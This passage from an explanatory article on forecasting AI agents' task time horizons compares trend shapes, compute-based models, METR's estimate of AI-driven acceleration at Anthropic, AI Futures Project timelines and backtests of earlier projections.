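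The growth rate supports the same conclusion. On a logarithmic chart, a sigmoid slows well before its inflection point, and by that point its doubling time is twice what it was at the start. On the original tasks, horizons doubled almost as fast after Claude 3.7 Sonnet as just before it, so growth hardly slowed around June 2025. METR's November 2026 update reports further gains.

The two-sigmoid version is harder to reject, because its reasoning curve doesn't pass its inflection point until June 2026 and METR can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours on the TH1.1 tasks. Its projection for the period before June does seem to have been too low, though. It roughly matched METR's long-run line, and doubling every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes gives about three hours in February 2026, a quarter of Opus 4.6's horizon.

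### The comparison with Moore's law

A trend can continue after the techniques that first produced it reach their limits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades while manufacturing methods changed. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and they moved to shorter wavelengths as each one reached its limit. In the early 2010s they also began to replace flat transistors with fin-shaped ones. Someone who extended the line in 1990 would have been about right for many years without knowing about any of these changes. A forecaster who extends METR's single line across model families is betting that AI developers will likewise keep finding new techniques to replace the old ones.

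Chipmakers had better grounds for that bet. They had changed methods many times, they published joint roadmaps, and they usually began developing the next method years before they needed it. The time-horizon record contains only two changes of recipe, first to chat models and then to reasoning models. That is too few to show how often jumps happen, as with the invented families A and B. Companies may be developing a successor to reasoning models, but outsiders have no roadmap to consult.

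The comparison also fails if a forecaster extends the wrong curve. Processor clock speeds rose along with transistor counts until the mid-2000s, when heat kept clock speeds from rising further. Transistor counts kept doubling, so Moore's law held, but a forecast that extended the clock-speed trend would have failed. Two measures of AI progress that once rose together can also diverge, as seems to have happened to time horizons with and without written reasoning.

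### Time horizons without a chain of thought

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measured what models can do without writing out any reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, puzzles, strategic reasoning and other subjects, and used prompts and fixed answer formats to prevent written reasoning. They then fitted METR's logistic curve to the success rates.

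GPT-5.5's 50% horizon under these conditions is about three minutes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in their summary of *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the best horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019. Leaving out any single model, or using only questions with measured human times, gives roughly the same rate.

This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between base models and reasoning, because the newest models are tested with their written reasoning removed. Under that condition, time horizons doubled yearly for seven years to reach three minutes with GPT-5.5. That 128-fold increase implies a starting point of about 1.5 seconds for GPT-2, close to METR's two seconds. METR's curve has since risen to at least 16 hours, over 300 times GPT-5.5's three minutes. Ward and colleagues find that the two trends diverge after GPT-4, and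 they attribute most of the later gains to written reasoning.

The result counts against the plateau that Ge and colleagues estimate for base models. If base models had levelled off after November 2024, horizons without written reasoning should have stalled, but they kept growing. METR's horizons doubled about 3.2 times a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The result also suggests that if reasoning stopped improving and nothing replaced it, they might still double about once a year.

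That estimate assumes the two sets of tasks are comparable, but most of the questions need only an answer, while METR's longer tasks require an agent to run commands and respond to the results. An agent that can test its code and read the error message learns things it could not work out by reasoning alone, so some of the 300-fold gap comes from using tools rather than from reasoning.

The human times are also less reliable than METR's. The researchers used measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's long-run figure of 196 days.

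To check the trend without human times, the researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini needed to solve each question. On that scale, the doubling time is 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days. But token counts don't measure how long a person would take, and this check drops every question that o3-mini failed in all eight attempts.

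A reasoning model with its reasoning suppressed also differs from a base model. Reinforcement learning changes the whole network, so it may have improved the model's immediate answers too. But a model that has learned to reason at length may do unusually badly when it has to answer immediately, which would make the measured growth too slow. Running METR's own tasks on a hybrid model, with its long reasoning switched on and then off, would be a closer comparison.

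### Growth that compute pays for

Computing power could explain steady growth across model families without any need for well-timed inventions. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule from this idea: time horizons grow in proportion to compute. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. If A doubles, the same training run achieves what used to take twice the compute. A new method such as reasoning counts as a rise in A, so the equations have no separate term for model families. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means that each improvement takes more effort than the last.

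Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles down only when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this takes a matter of months at recent growth rates, so they ignore the transition. They also assume that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

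growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant too. If it remains constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two groups of models that each include several sizes built with nearly the same algorithms. When horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, each group should form a straight line with the same slope. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within groups, and 95% after correcting for smaller models trained on more data than their size called for. The estimated slope, ε, is 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes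 the horizon 2.8 times as long.

The test provides little evidence about reasoning models because neither group contains any. The researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The largest models fall slightly below the line, which suggests that extra compute may have diminishing returns.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. Agents would therefore reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

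The delay is longer at 80% because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose horizons double every 7 months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months after that. A target one doubling beyond the horizon at the end of 2028 would then arrive 7 months later than on the old trend, and a target five doublings beyond it would arrive 35 months later. The 80% horizon is two to two and a half doublings behind the 50% horizon, so reaching the same target at 80% takes that many more doublings at the slower rate. If extra compute does bring diminishing returns, the delays grow. For a one-week horizon at 50%, the delay rises from two years to seven.

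Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that growth is proportional only if compute, not researchers, limits research. Their model rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Including human researchers in the model changes little, because halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%. But that calculation uses OpenAI's staff numbers, which grew 1.6-fold a year, and AI labour could grow much faster.

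The model also requires horizons to have grown at a constant rate, but their growth has sped up. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is two thirds of its estimate since 2019. Compute growth would have had to speed up by half to match, but in the researchers' own data, OpenAI's compute grew at a nearly constant rate. Compute can therefore explain the long-run slope more easily than the recent acceleration.

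### A temporary lift from reinforcement learning

Developers can speed up progress by moving compute to a better use, even if they don't buy it any faster. A forecaster writing online in early 2026 used this to explain the bend. In this account, reinforcement learning at first used a tiny part of training compute, so developers could increase it enormously while adding little to the total. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as total compute.

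Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total. If developers increase reinforcement learning compute 20-fold each year, its share reaches 5% after one year and 25% after two. A third year at that rate would take the share to 125%, which is impossible. Growth in reinforcement learning compute therefore has to slow during that year, even if reinforcement learning still works as well as ever.

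The forecaster expected horizon growth to start slowing in 2026 and to return to one doubling every seven months in 2027. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, horizons would be about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. That gain, equal to two years of progress at the seven-month rate, would remain after growth slowed. The speedup would in effect be a level shift spread over two years, and anyone who fitted a line only to those years would mistake it for a lasting change of slope.

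This account fits the compute data better than strict proportionality does, because horizon growth sped up while compute growth did not. It could also explain why non-reasoning models improved quickly in 2024, if developers had already given them more reinforcement learning.

A commenter saw a similar pattern in METR's 80% horizons, with little growth after GPT-4, then a rapid rise, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. The Decoder points out that Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. This is weak support, because METR's formula can give an agent a shorter 80% horizon when it gets better at long tasks.

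Outsiders can't check the central claim without the companies' unpublished figures for reinforcement learning. The predicted slowdown was not visible at the start of 2026. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew by 1.3 doublings in under three months. One pair of models is weak evidence against the forecast, which also covers 2027.

According to the forecaster, AI good enough to speed up research inside the companies could prevent a slowdown. If the fast trend continued, AI might double the speed of that research by around early 2028. METR now estimates that a speed-up of about this size had already happened at Anthropic by October 2026.

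### AI that speeds up AI research

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training, compute and test results, including results for three unreleased models. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

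The estimate depends on which models the analysis includes and how it treats them:

| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's models, allowing for a one-off jump at Claude Mythos | 1.4 times |
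| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The value for all developers and the range of alternatives come from an unsigned summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the rise is catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

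METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that number very uncertain. If progress runs at 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else for about 0.2. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet replace them.

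The timing is part of the published evidence. Rodriguez points out in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but she argues that they don't explain why it has lasted.

Employees' reports are less useful. In informal polls, those who used the newest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, but METR regards this as very weak evidence. Even an accurate figure for one person's work would not show how much AI speeds up the whole company, because a researcher who writes code ten times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

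Estimates of the effect based on productivity differ. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), first author on METR's original study, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the quality of each line had not changed, and others at METR disagree with him. Todd had judged earlier in 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Claude Mythos.

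METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't settle the matter or verify the 80% figure, which is METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He accepts that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly by how much.

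### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

Ord reads the index differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for this jump, he finds that progress since October 2025 has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The example of the two invented families showed the same problem.

The unreleased models help to distinguish a one-time jump from faster growth, because they came after Mythos. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Ord's figure is still above one, so he and METR disagree more about how large the acceleration is than about whether it exists. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the index was only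 the main part that Anthropic left in the public version, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result with public data but ended up convinced by it.

Imas and Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR says that growth in training compute did not speed up, but this addresses only part of their argument. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, experiments also take compute, and running more of them speeds up progress in algorithms. If Anthropic increased its spending on experiments, staff or data faster than before, progress could have sped up without faster growth in training compute. Better AI also makes such spending more productive, and its usefulness depends on that spending, since an assistant that can set up ten experiments in a day is worth little to a company that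 can afford to run only one. The effects of better AI and higher spending are therefore hard to separate.

The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would make a return to normal growth look like an acceleration. Infobae reports that METR itself raises this possibility, along with the objection that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may overstate real improvement.

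An acceleration that began in October 2025, whatever its cause, would be a change of slope without a new model family, since the leading models before and after that date are all reasoning models. Epoch AI's separate lines would not show the change, because all reasoning models share one straight line. A forecaster who has separated the families therefore still needs to check whether the reasoning line bends. If time horizons accelerated as much as Anthropic's index did, the 113-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 would shrink to about 59 days at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or to 81 days at 1.4 times.

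Later index scores could help show which explanation is right. A larger training run or a shift of compute into reinforcement learning should raise the index once, after which it would go back to growing at its earlier rate. If AI is the main cause, the speed-up should grow as models improve, unless research runs short of compute, data or ideas. METR saw no evidence of a shortage that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

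## Turning a fitted trend into a dated forecast

Once a forecaster has chosen a growth rate, two more numbers give a date: the time horizon of the best agent today and the target horizon. If the horizon is now h and doubles every D days, it will be h · 2^(t/D) after t days. Setting that equal to the target and solving for t gives

days to target = doubling time × log2(target / present horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

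Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. A working month is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31 times that horizon, or 4.97 doublings. At 130.8 days per doubling, agents would reach a one-month horizon 650 days after the release, in early September 2027. The table in this section repeats the calculation for METR's three doubling times on the TH1.1 tasks, which differ only in the year the fit begins.

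| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Working week (40 hours) | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | June 2027 | late July 2028 | July 2030 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | December 2026 | early September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | August 2026 | early February 2027 | December 2027 |

The choice of first year moves the forecast date for a one-working-month horizon by almost 18 months. The table shows that dependence and is not a current forecast, because newer agents have overtaken Opus 4.5 and METR later corrected Opus 4.5's horizon to 293 minutes. The correction alone delays every date in the middle row by 17 days.

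If a forecast starts from a single model, chance error in that model's estimated horizon also shifts the date. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a published horizon of 12 hours. Starting there and doubling every 130.8 days, the trend would reach the working month in June 2027. Starting from the model's lowest alternative estimate, 5 hours 20 minutes, it would get there in November 2027.

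A forecaster can instead read the date off the fitted line. The date then depends less on chance in any one model's result, but it ignores any real lead that the newest models have. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) did this in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will use coding agents to build software they now buy. Their line through frontier models since 2019 reaches a time horizon of one working month in November 2028, about four months later than the calculation from Opus 4.5, because the newest models lie above the long-run line.

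### Errors of level and errors of slope

An error that shifts every horizon by the same factor, such as one in METR's human times, delays the forecast date by a fixed amount. If agents' true horizons are a tenth of the measured ones, they are 3.3 doublings further from any target. That adds about two years at seven months per doubling, or 14 months at 130.8 days per doubling.

Requiring higher reliability also makes the forecast date later, because 80% horizons are shorter than 50% horizons. On the trend since 2023, Malo and colleagues project a time horizon of one working month for September 2027 at 50% reliability and September 2028 at 80%, one year later. On the slower trend since 2019, the dates are November 2028 and August 2030, 21 months apart.

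METR's chart also dates models by their public release. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before releasing it. A forecast of when companies will have a capability in-house should therefore be about six weeks earlier.

The kind of work can shift the trend's level much further. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. At 130.8 days per doubling, the first difference makes a forecast date about 19 months earlier, and the second makes it four to seven months later.

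An error in the slope throws a forecast date off by more the further ahead one projects, because the error accumulates with every doubling. In the table above, the dates from the fastest and slowest trends differ by 10 months for a working week, 18 months for a working month and 30 months for a working year. A forecaster who is unsure of the slope can therefore make useful forecasts for the next two or three doublings, but much less useful ones for the next nine.

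A gap between the benchmark and real work can be an error of level or of slope. Redwood Research finds that the gap for internal company tasks does not seem to be growing rapidly, which would make it mainly an error of level. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's line predict. If he is right, a forecast about such work needs a lower slope, because a fixed delay won't correct it.

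### What a confidence band leaves out

Forecasters often show uncertainty as a shaded band around the line. Malo and colleagues made theirs by resampling. A program draws models at random from the list of frontier models since 2023 to make a new list of the same length, so some models appear twice and others not at all. It fits a straight line to the new list and records when that line reaches the target. The program repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 90% of the dates form the band. For a working month at 50% reliability, the band runs from April 2027 to February 2028.

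The slower trend fitted from 2019 gives November 2028, nine months after the uncertainty band ends. The resampling was done correctly, but it drew only from models released since 2023, so the band could not include the effect of starting in 2019.

The band also assumes that the trend is a straight line. If every past model lay exactly on the line, each draw would produce the same fit and the band would have no width, even if growth were about to slow. Resampling measures how much the fitted line depends on which models are in the data, not the chance that the next few years follow a different curve. Moss's four trend shapes show how far curves that fit equally well can diverge.

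Resampling past models also cannot account for a new model family. Resampling the chat models of 2023 could not have produced a reasoning model, and the same is true today of whatever replaces reasoning models. The jump to reasoning models affects the forecast's uncertainty band only by changing the fitted slope.

Malo and colleagues also say that their bands "reflect variation across the selected models, not uncertainty in METR's task sample." They call their dates an extrapolation, not a forecast. A line they fitted to earlier models was too low for every later one.

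Their forecast also depends on which models they include. Following METR, they omit models with horizons above 16 hours, and leaving out points because they are high tends to flatten a trend line. Their September 2027 date implies that the line is at about 10 hours in April 2026, when the chart's highest model came out with a horizon of 17.4 hours. That model's horizon is uncertain enough to justify leaving it out, but a forecaster should also report the date with it included.

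### Curves steeper than exponential

All the dates so far assume a constant doubling time. On a steeper curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, relied on such a curve.

Even a modest reduction in the doubling time makes the forecast dates much earlier. If the first doubling after Opus 4.5 takes 130.8 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, agents would reach a working month in May 2027 instead of September 2027, and a working year in January 2028 instead of December 2028. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 130.8/0.1 = 1,308 days, so the horizon would become infinite in June 2029.

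People seem able to carry on projects of almost any length, so an agent with the same general skills might have an infinite time horizon, with no limit on the length of task it could complete. Exponential growth gives a finite horizon at every date, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point for agents to match people in this respect. AI that speeds up AI research could also make growth faster than exponential.

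Past estimates offer some support for a trend that keeps steepening. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. However, a single lasting change of rate would also make later estimates shorter, and Epoch AI's comparison could not distinguish such a change from several steepening curves. Greenblatt described progress in 2025 as probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster.

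METR's formula gives a reason to doubt that the horizon will become infinite. The 50% horizon is 2^(a/b), so for any finite a it becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, which would make an agent as likely to finish a year-long task as a one-minute task. METR's tests in March 2026 found that one value of b for all agents predicted results best, so there is no clear sign that b is falling. The trend could still steepen more mildly, because a can rise faster and faster while b stays the same.

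An online proposal avoids the problem by comparing agents with people at each task length instead of with a fixed 50%. A curve fitted to the results of METR's testers implies that they would succeed on only about 3% of month-long tasks. The proposal defines the human-relative horizon as the longest task on which the agent is still more reliable than the testers. If the testers' curve has the constants aH and bH, the two curves cross where

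log2(t) = (a − aH) / (b − bH)

Agents already have a higher a than people, so they do better on very short tasks, but their success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. As b approaches bH, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon grows without limit. This only requires the agent's success rate to fall as slowly with task length as people's does, even if the agent isn't equally good at tasks of every length.

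By this measure, GPT-5 had a horizon of 4.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours at 50% reliability. An exponential fit gave a doubling time of 1.9 months, and a hyperbolic fit projected that agents would overtake METR's testers at every task length by about mid-2026. For hypothetical testers who did better on the longest tasks, the projected date was in 2027.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how sensitive the measure is to assumptions about human performance. The model's human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, it would be 36 minutes. The person who proposed the measure warned against taking the larger figure literally and called for better human data.

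The trouble comes from dividing by a small difference between two uncertain numbers. An agent can also lengthen its human-relative horizon by failing some easy tasks, because those failures flatten its curve. Beating the testers on month-long tasks would mean little if the agent and the testers both succeeded about 3% of the time. Fixed reliability levels do have the weakness the proposal identifies, but the proposal can't yet be used to forecast a date.

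### Giving each curve a weight

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can give each one a probability. Suppose the best agent has a horizon of 10 hours and the target is 160 hours, four doublings away.

| Curve | Doubling time | Horizon at month 8 | Horizon at month 16 | Reaches 160 hours | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line through all models | 6 months | 25 hours | 63 hours | month 24 | 40% |
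| Separate line for the newest family | 4 months | 40 hours | 160 hours | month 16 | 35% |
| Newest family, then a slowdown | 4 months, then 12 from month 8 | 40 hours | 63 hours | month 32 | 25% |

The slowdown could come from slower growth in computing power. No curve predicts a date exactly, so suppose that each date has a normal error with a standard deviation of four months. To find the chance that agents reach the target by month 24, the forecaster works out the chance under each curve, multiplies it by the curve's weight and adds the results. The chances are 50% for the single line, 98% for the separate line and 2% for the slowdown:

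0.40 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.55

The same calculation gives a 27% probability by month 18 and 80% by month 30. The median is month 23, close to the single line's date, but the 90% range runs from about month 12 to month 35. The single line alone would give a 90% range of months 17 to 31, a little over half as wide. Averaging the three dates would have given nearly the same central date but would not have shown the wider range.

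The weights are judgements. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the single line to the slowdown delays the median by only two and a half months but cuts the chance of success by month 30 from 80% to 68%. Tests on models left out of the fit, as in Epoch AI's comparison, should inform the weights. Past data can't set the weight on a slowdown that hasn't happened yet, so that weight has to come from evidence about what would cause the slowdown. A forecaster who thinks the trend could plausibly steepen should add a row for it.

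New measurements can then change the weights. In the example, a horizon of 40 hours at month 8 would be evidence against the single line, but it would fit either steady growth in the newest family or a coming slowdown. A horizon of 63 hours at month 16 would fit both the slowdown and the single line, so it would take the two measurements together to identify the slowdown.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach on a larger scale in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They advise planners to compare several imperfect signals and to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of relying on one date. They also advise planners to name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider, such as agents completing several-week software projects on their own.

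### How the AI Futures Project uses time horizons

The AI Futures Project first used METR's horizons to forecast what it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model estimates the horizon such a system would need, then the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) needed to reach that horizon.

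The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed both the slope and the target. The forecasters reduced the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In a simple exponential, shortening the doubling time matters more than lowering the required horizon. In April 2026, the highest 80% horizon on METR's chart was 3.1 hours. A horizon of three working years is 10.9 doublings longer, which would take 60 months at the old rate. Shortening the doubling time to four months removes 16 months, and lowering the requirement to one year removes another six. The group's model is more complicated, so these numbers don't reproduce its medians.

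By August the group considered time horizons too weak to use alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses": nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree strongly about how much the trend should steepen as effective compute grows. The group therefore combined horizons with two other anchors, coding uplift and company revenue, and each forecaster weighted the three.

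Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the projection formula applies to it directly. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

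The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because the target is easier to define and the result depends less on steepening, although the starting value is harder to measure. Anthropic employees' reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the forecasters think employees probably overestimate it. The revenue anchor assumes that the leading company's annual revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and it requires a guess about how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

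All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the same people had chosen the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unidentified errors.

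The group also compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. At 75%, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and its Automated Coder would stretch to 28, putting the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

METR's report on Anthropic in autumn 2026 changed the forecasts far more than any new time-horizon estimate had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its former pace. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Their November update focuses on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely entirely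 on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
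| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only singularity | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model still uses time horizons as one of its three anchors for the Automated Coder, although the simple methods in the table do not include them. The February 2027 median comes from runs that the model's builders had considered very unlikely, and they have not established why the model was wrong. Several of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic alone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be.

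All the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that Eli Lifland's median was about 2030 before METR's report. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and points out that small changes in acceleration can move such dates a long way.

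The group assumed in its August forecasts that development would go as fast as technically feasible, and in its November forecast for 2027 that there would be "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If companies or governments slow development and the milestone does not arrive in 2027, the missed date alone won't prove the forecast wrong.

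## Comparing earlier projections with later models

Some projections of time horizons are now old enough to check. To test one, a forecaster freezes the data at a past date, draws the line that those data support, extends it, and compares it with models released afterwards. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves did this repeatedly with a moving cut-off date. A single cut-off date is enough to see how far a particular line missed, and in which direction. Because horizons grow by multiplication, the natural unit for the miss is the doubling:

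error = log2(measured horizon / projected horizon)

An error of 1 means the measured horizon was twice as long as projected, and an error of −1 means it was half as long.

### The seven-month line of March 2025

When METR published its first study, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 56 minutes on the original tasks. In the study's data, the horizon doubled every 213 days (about seven months) over the long run, but every 110 days from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the release dates of later models.

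| Model | Release | Seven-month line | 110-day line | Measured | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 min | 77 min | 94 min | original |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87 min | 131 min | 110 min | original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 95 min | 157 min | 137 min | original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 136 min | 313 min | 289 min | original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.9 hours | 8.3 hours | 12 hours | TH1.1 |
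| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.5 hours | 12 hours | at least 16 hours | TH1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 5.7 hours | 31 hours | about 40 hours | TH2 |

The value for xAI's Grok 4 comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread covering METR's results as they appeared.

The first four rows test the projections most cleanly because METR measured those models on the same tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The seven-month line was too low for all four, by 0.6 doublings on average and by 1.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. The 110-day line was too low for o3 and slightly too high for the other three. It missed by an average of 0.2 doublings.

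The slow line may be too low partly because it starts from an underestimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, which could be anywhere from 28 to 94 minutes on these tasks. If the true horizon were 1.4 times METR's measurement, the corrected line would fit o3 and GPT-5 almost exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 would still be 1.5 times above the line, so an underestimated starting point does not explain the growing gap.

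The fast line's success is partly due to hindsight, however. A forecaster in March 2025 who started the fit at GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o would have found a doubling time of 211 days, almost the same as the seven-month trend. Getting the fast line required starting at the end of the plateau that followed GPT-4 and relying on nine months of releases, and nobody could have known then that those months were a better guide than the previous six years.

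Below the fourth row, both the tasks and the fitting method change. The move to TH1.1 hardly changes the starting point, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on it is 60 minutes. The correction to the fitting method matters more, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even so, the slow line's value of 2.9 hours is far too low. It is little more than half of METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, which is 5 hours 20 minutes. The fast line's 8.3 hours lies between that estimate and the published one.

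### A second cut-off in January 2026

METR's three doubling times from January 2026 provide another test. The table uses each of them to project forward from Claude Opus 4.5. The starting value is that model's corrected horizon of 293 minutes because METR calculated the later values with the corrected method.

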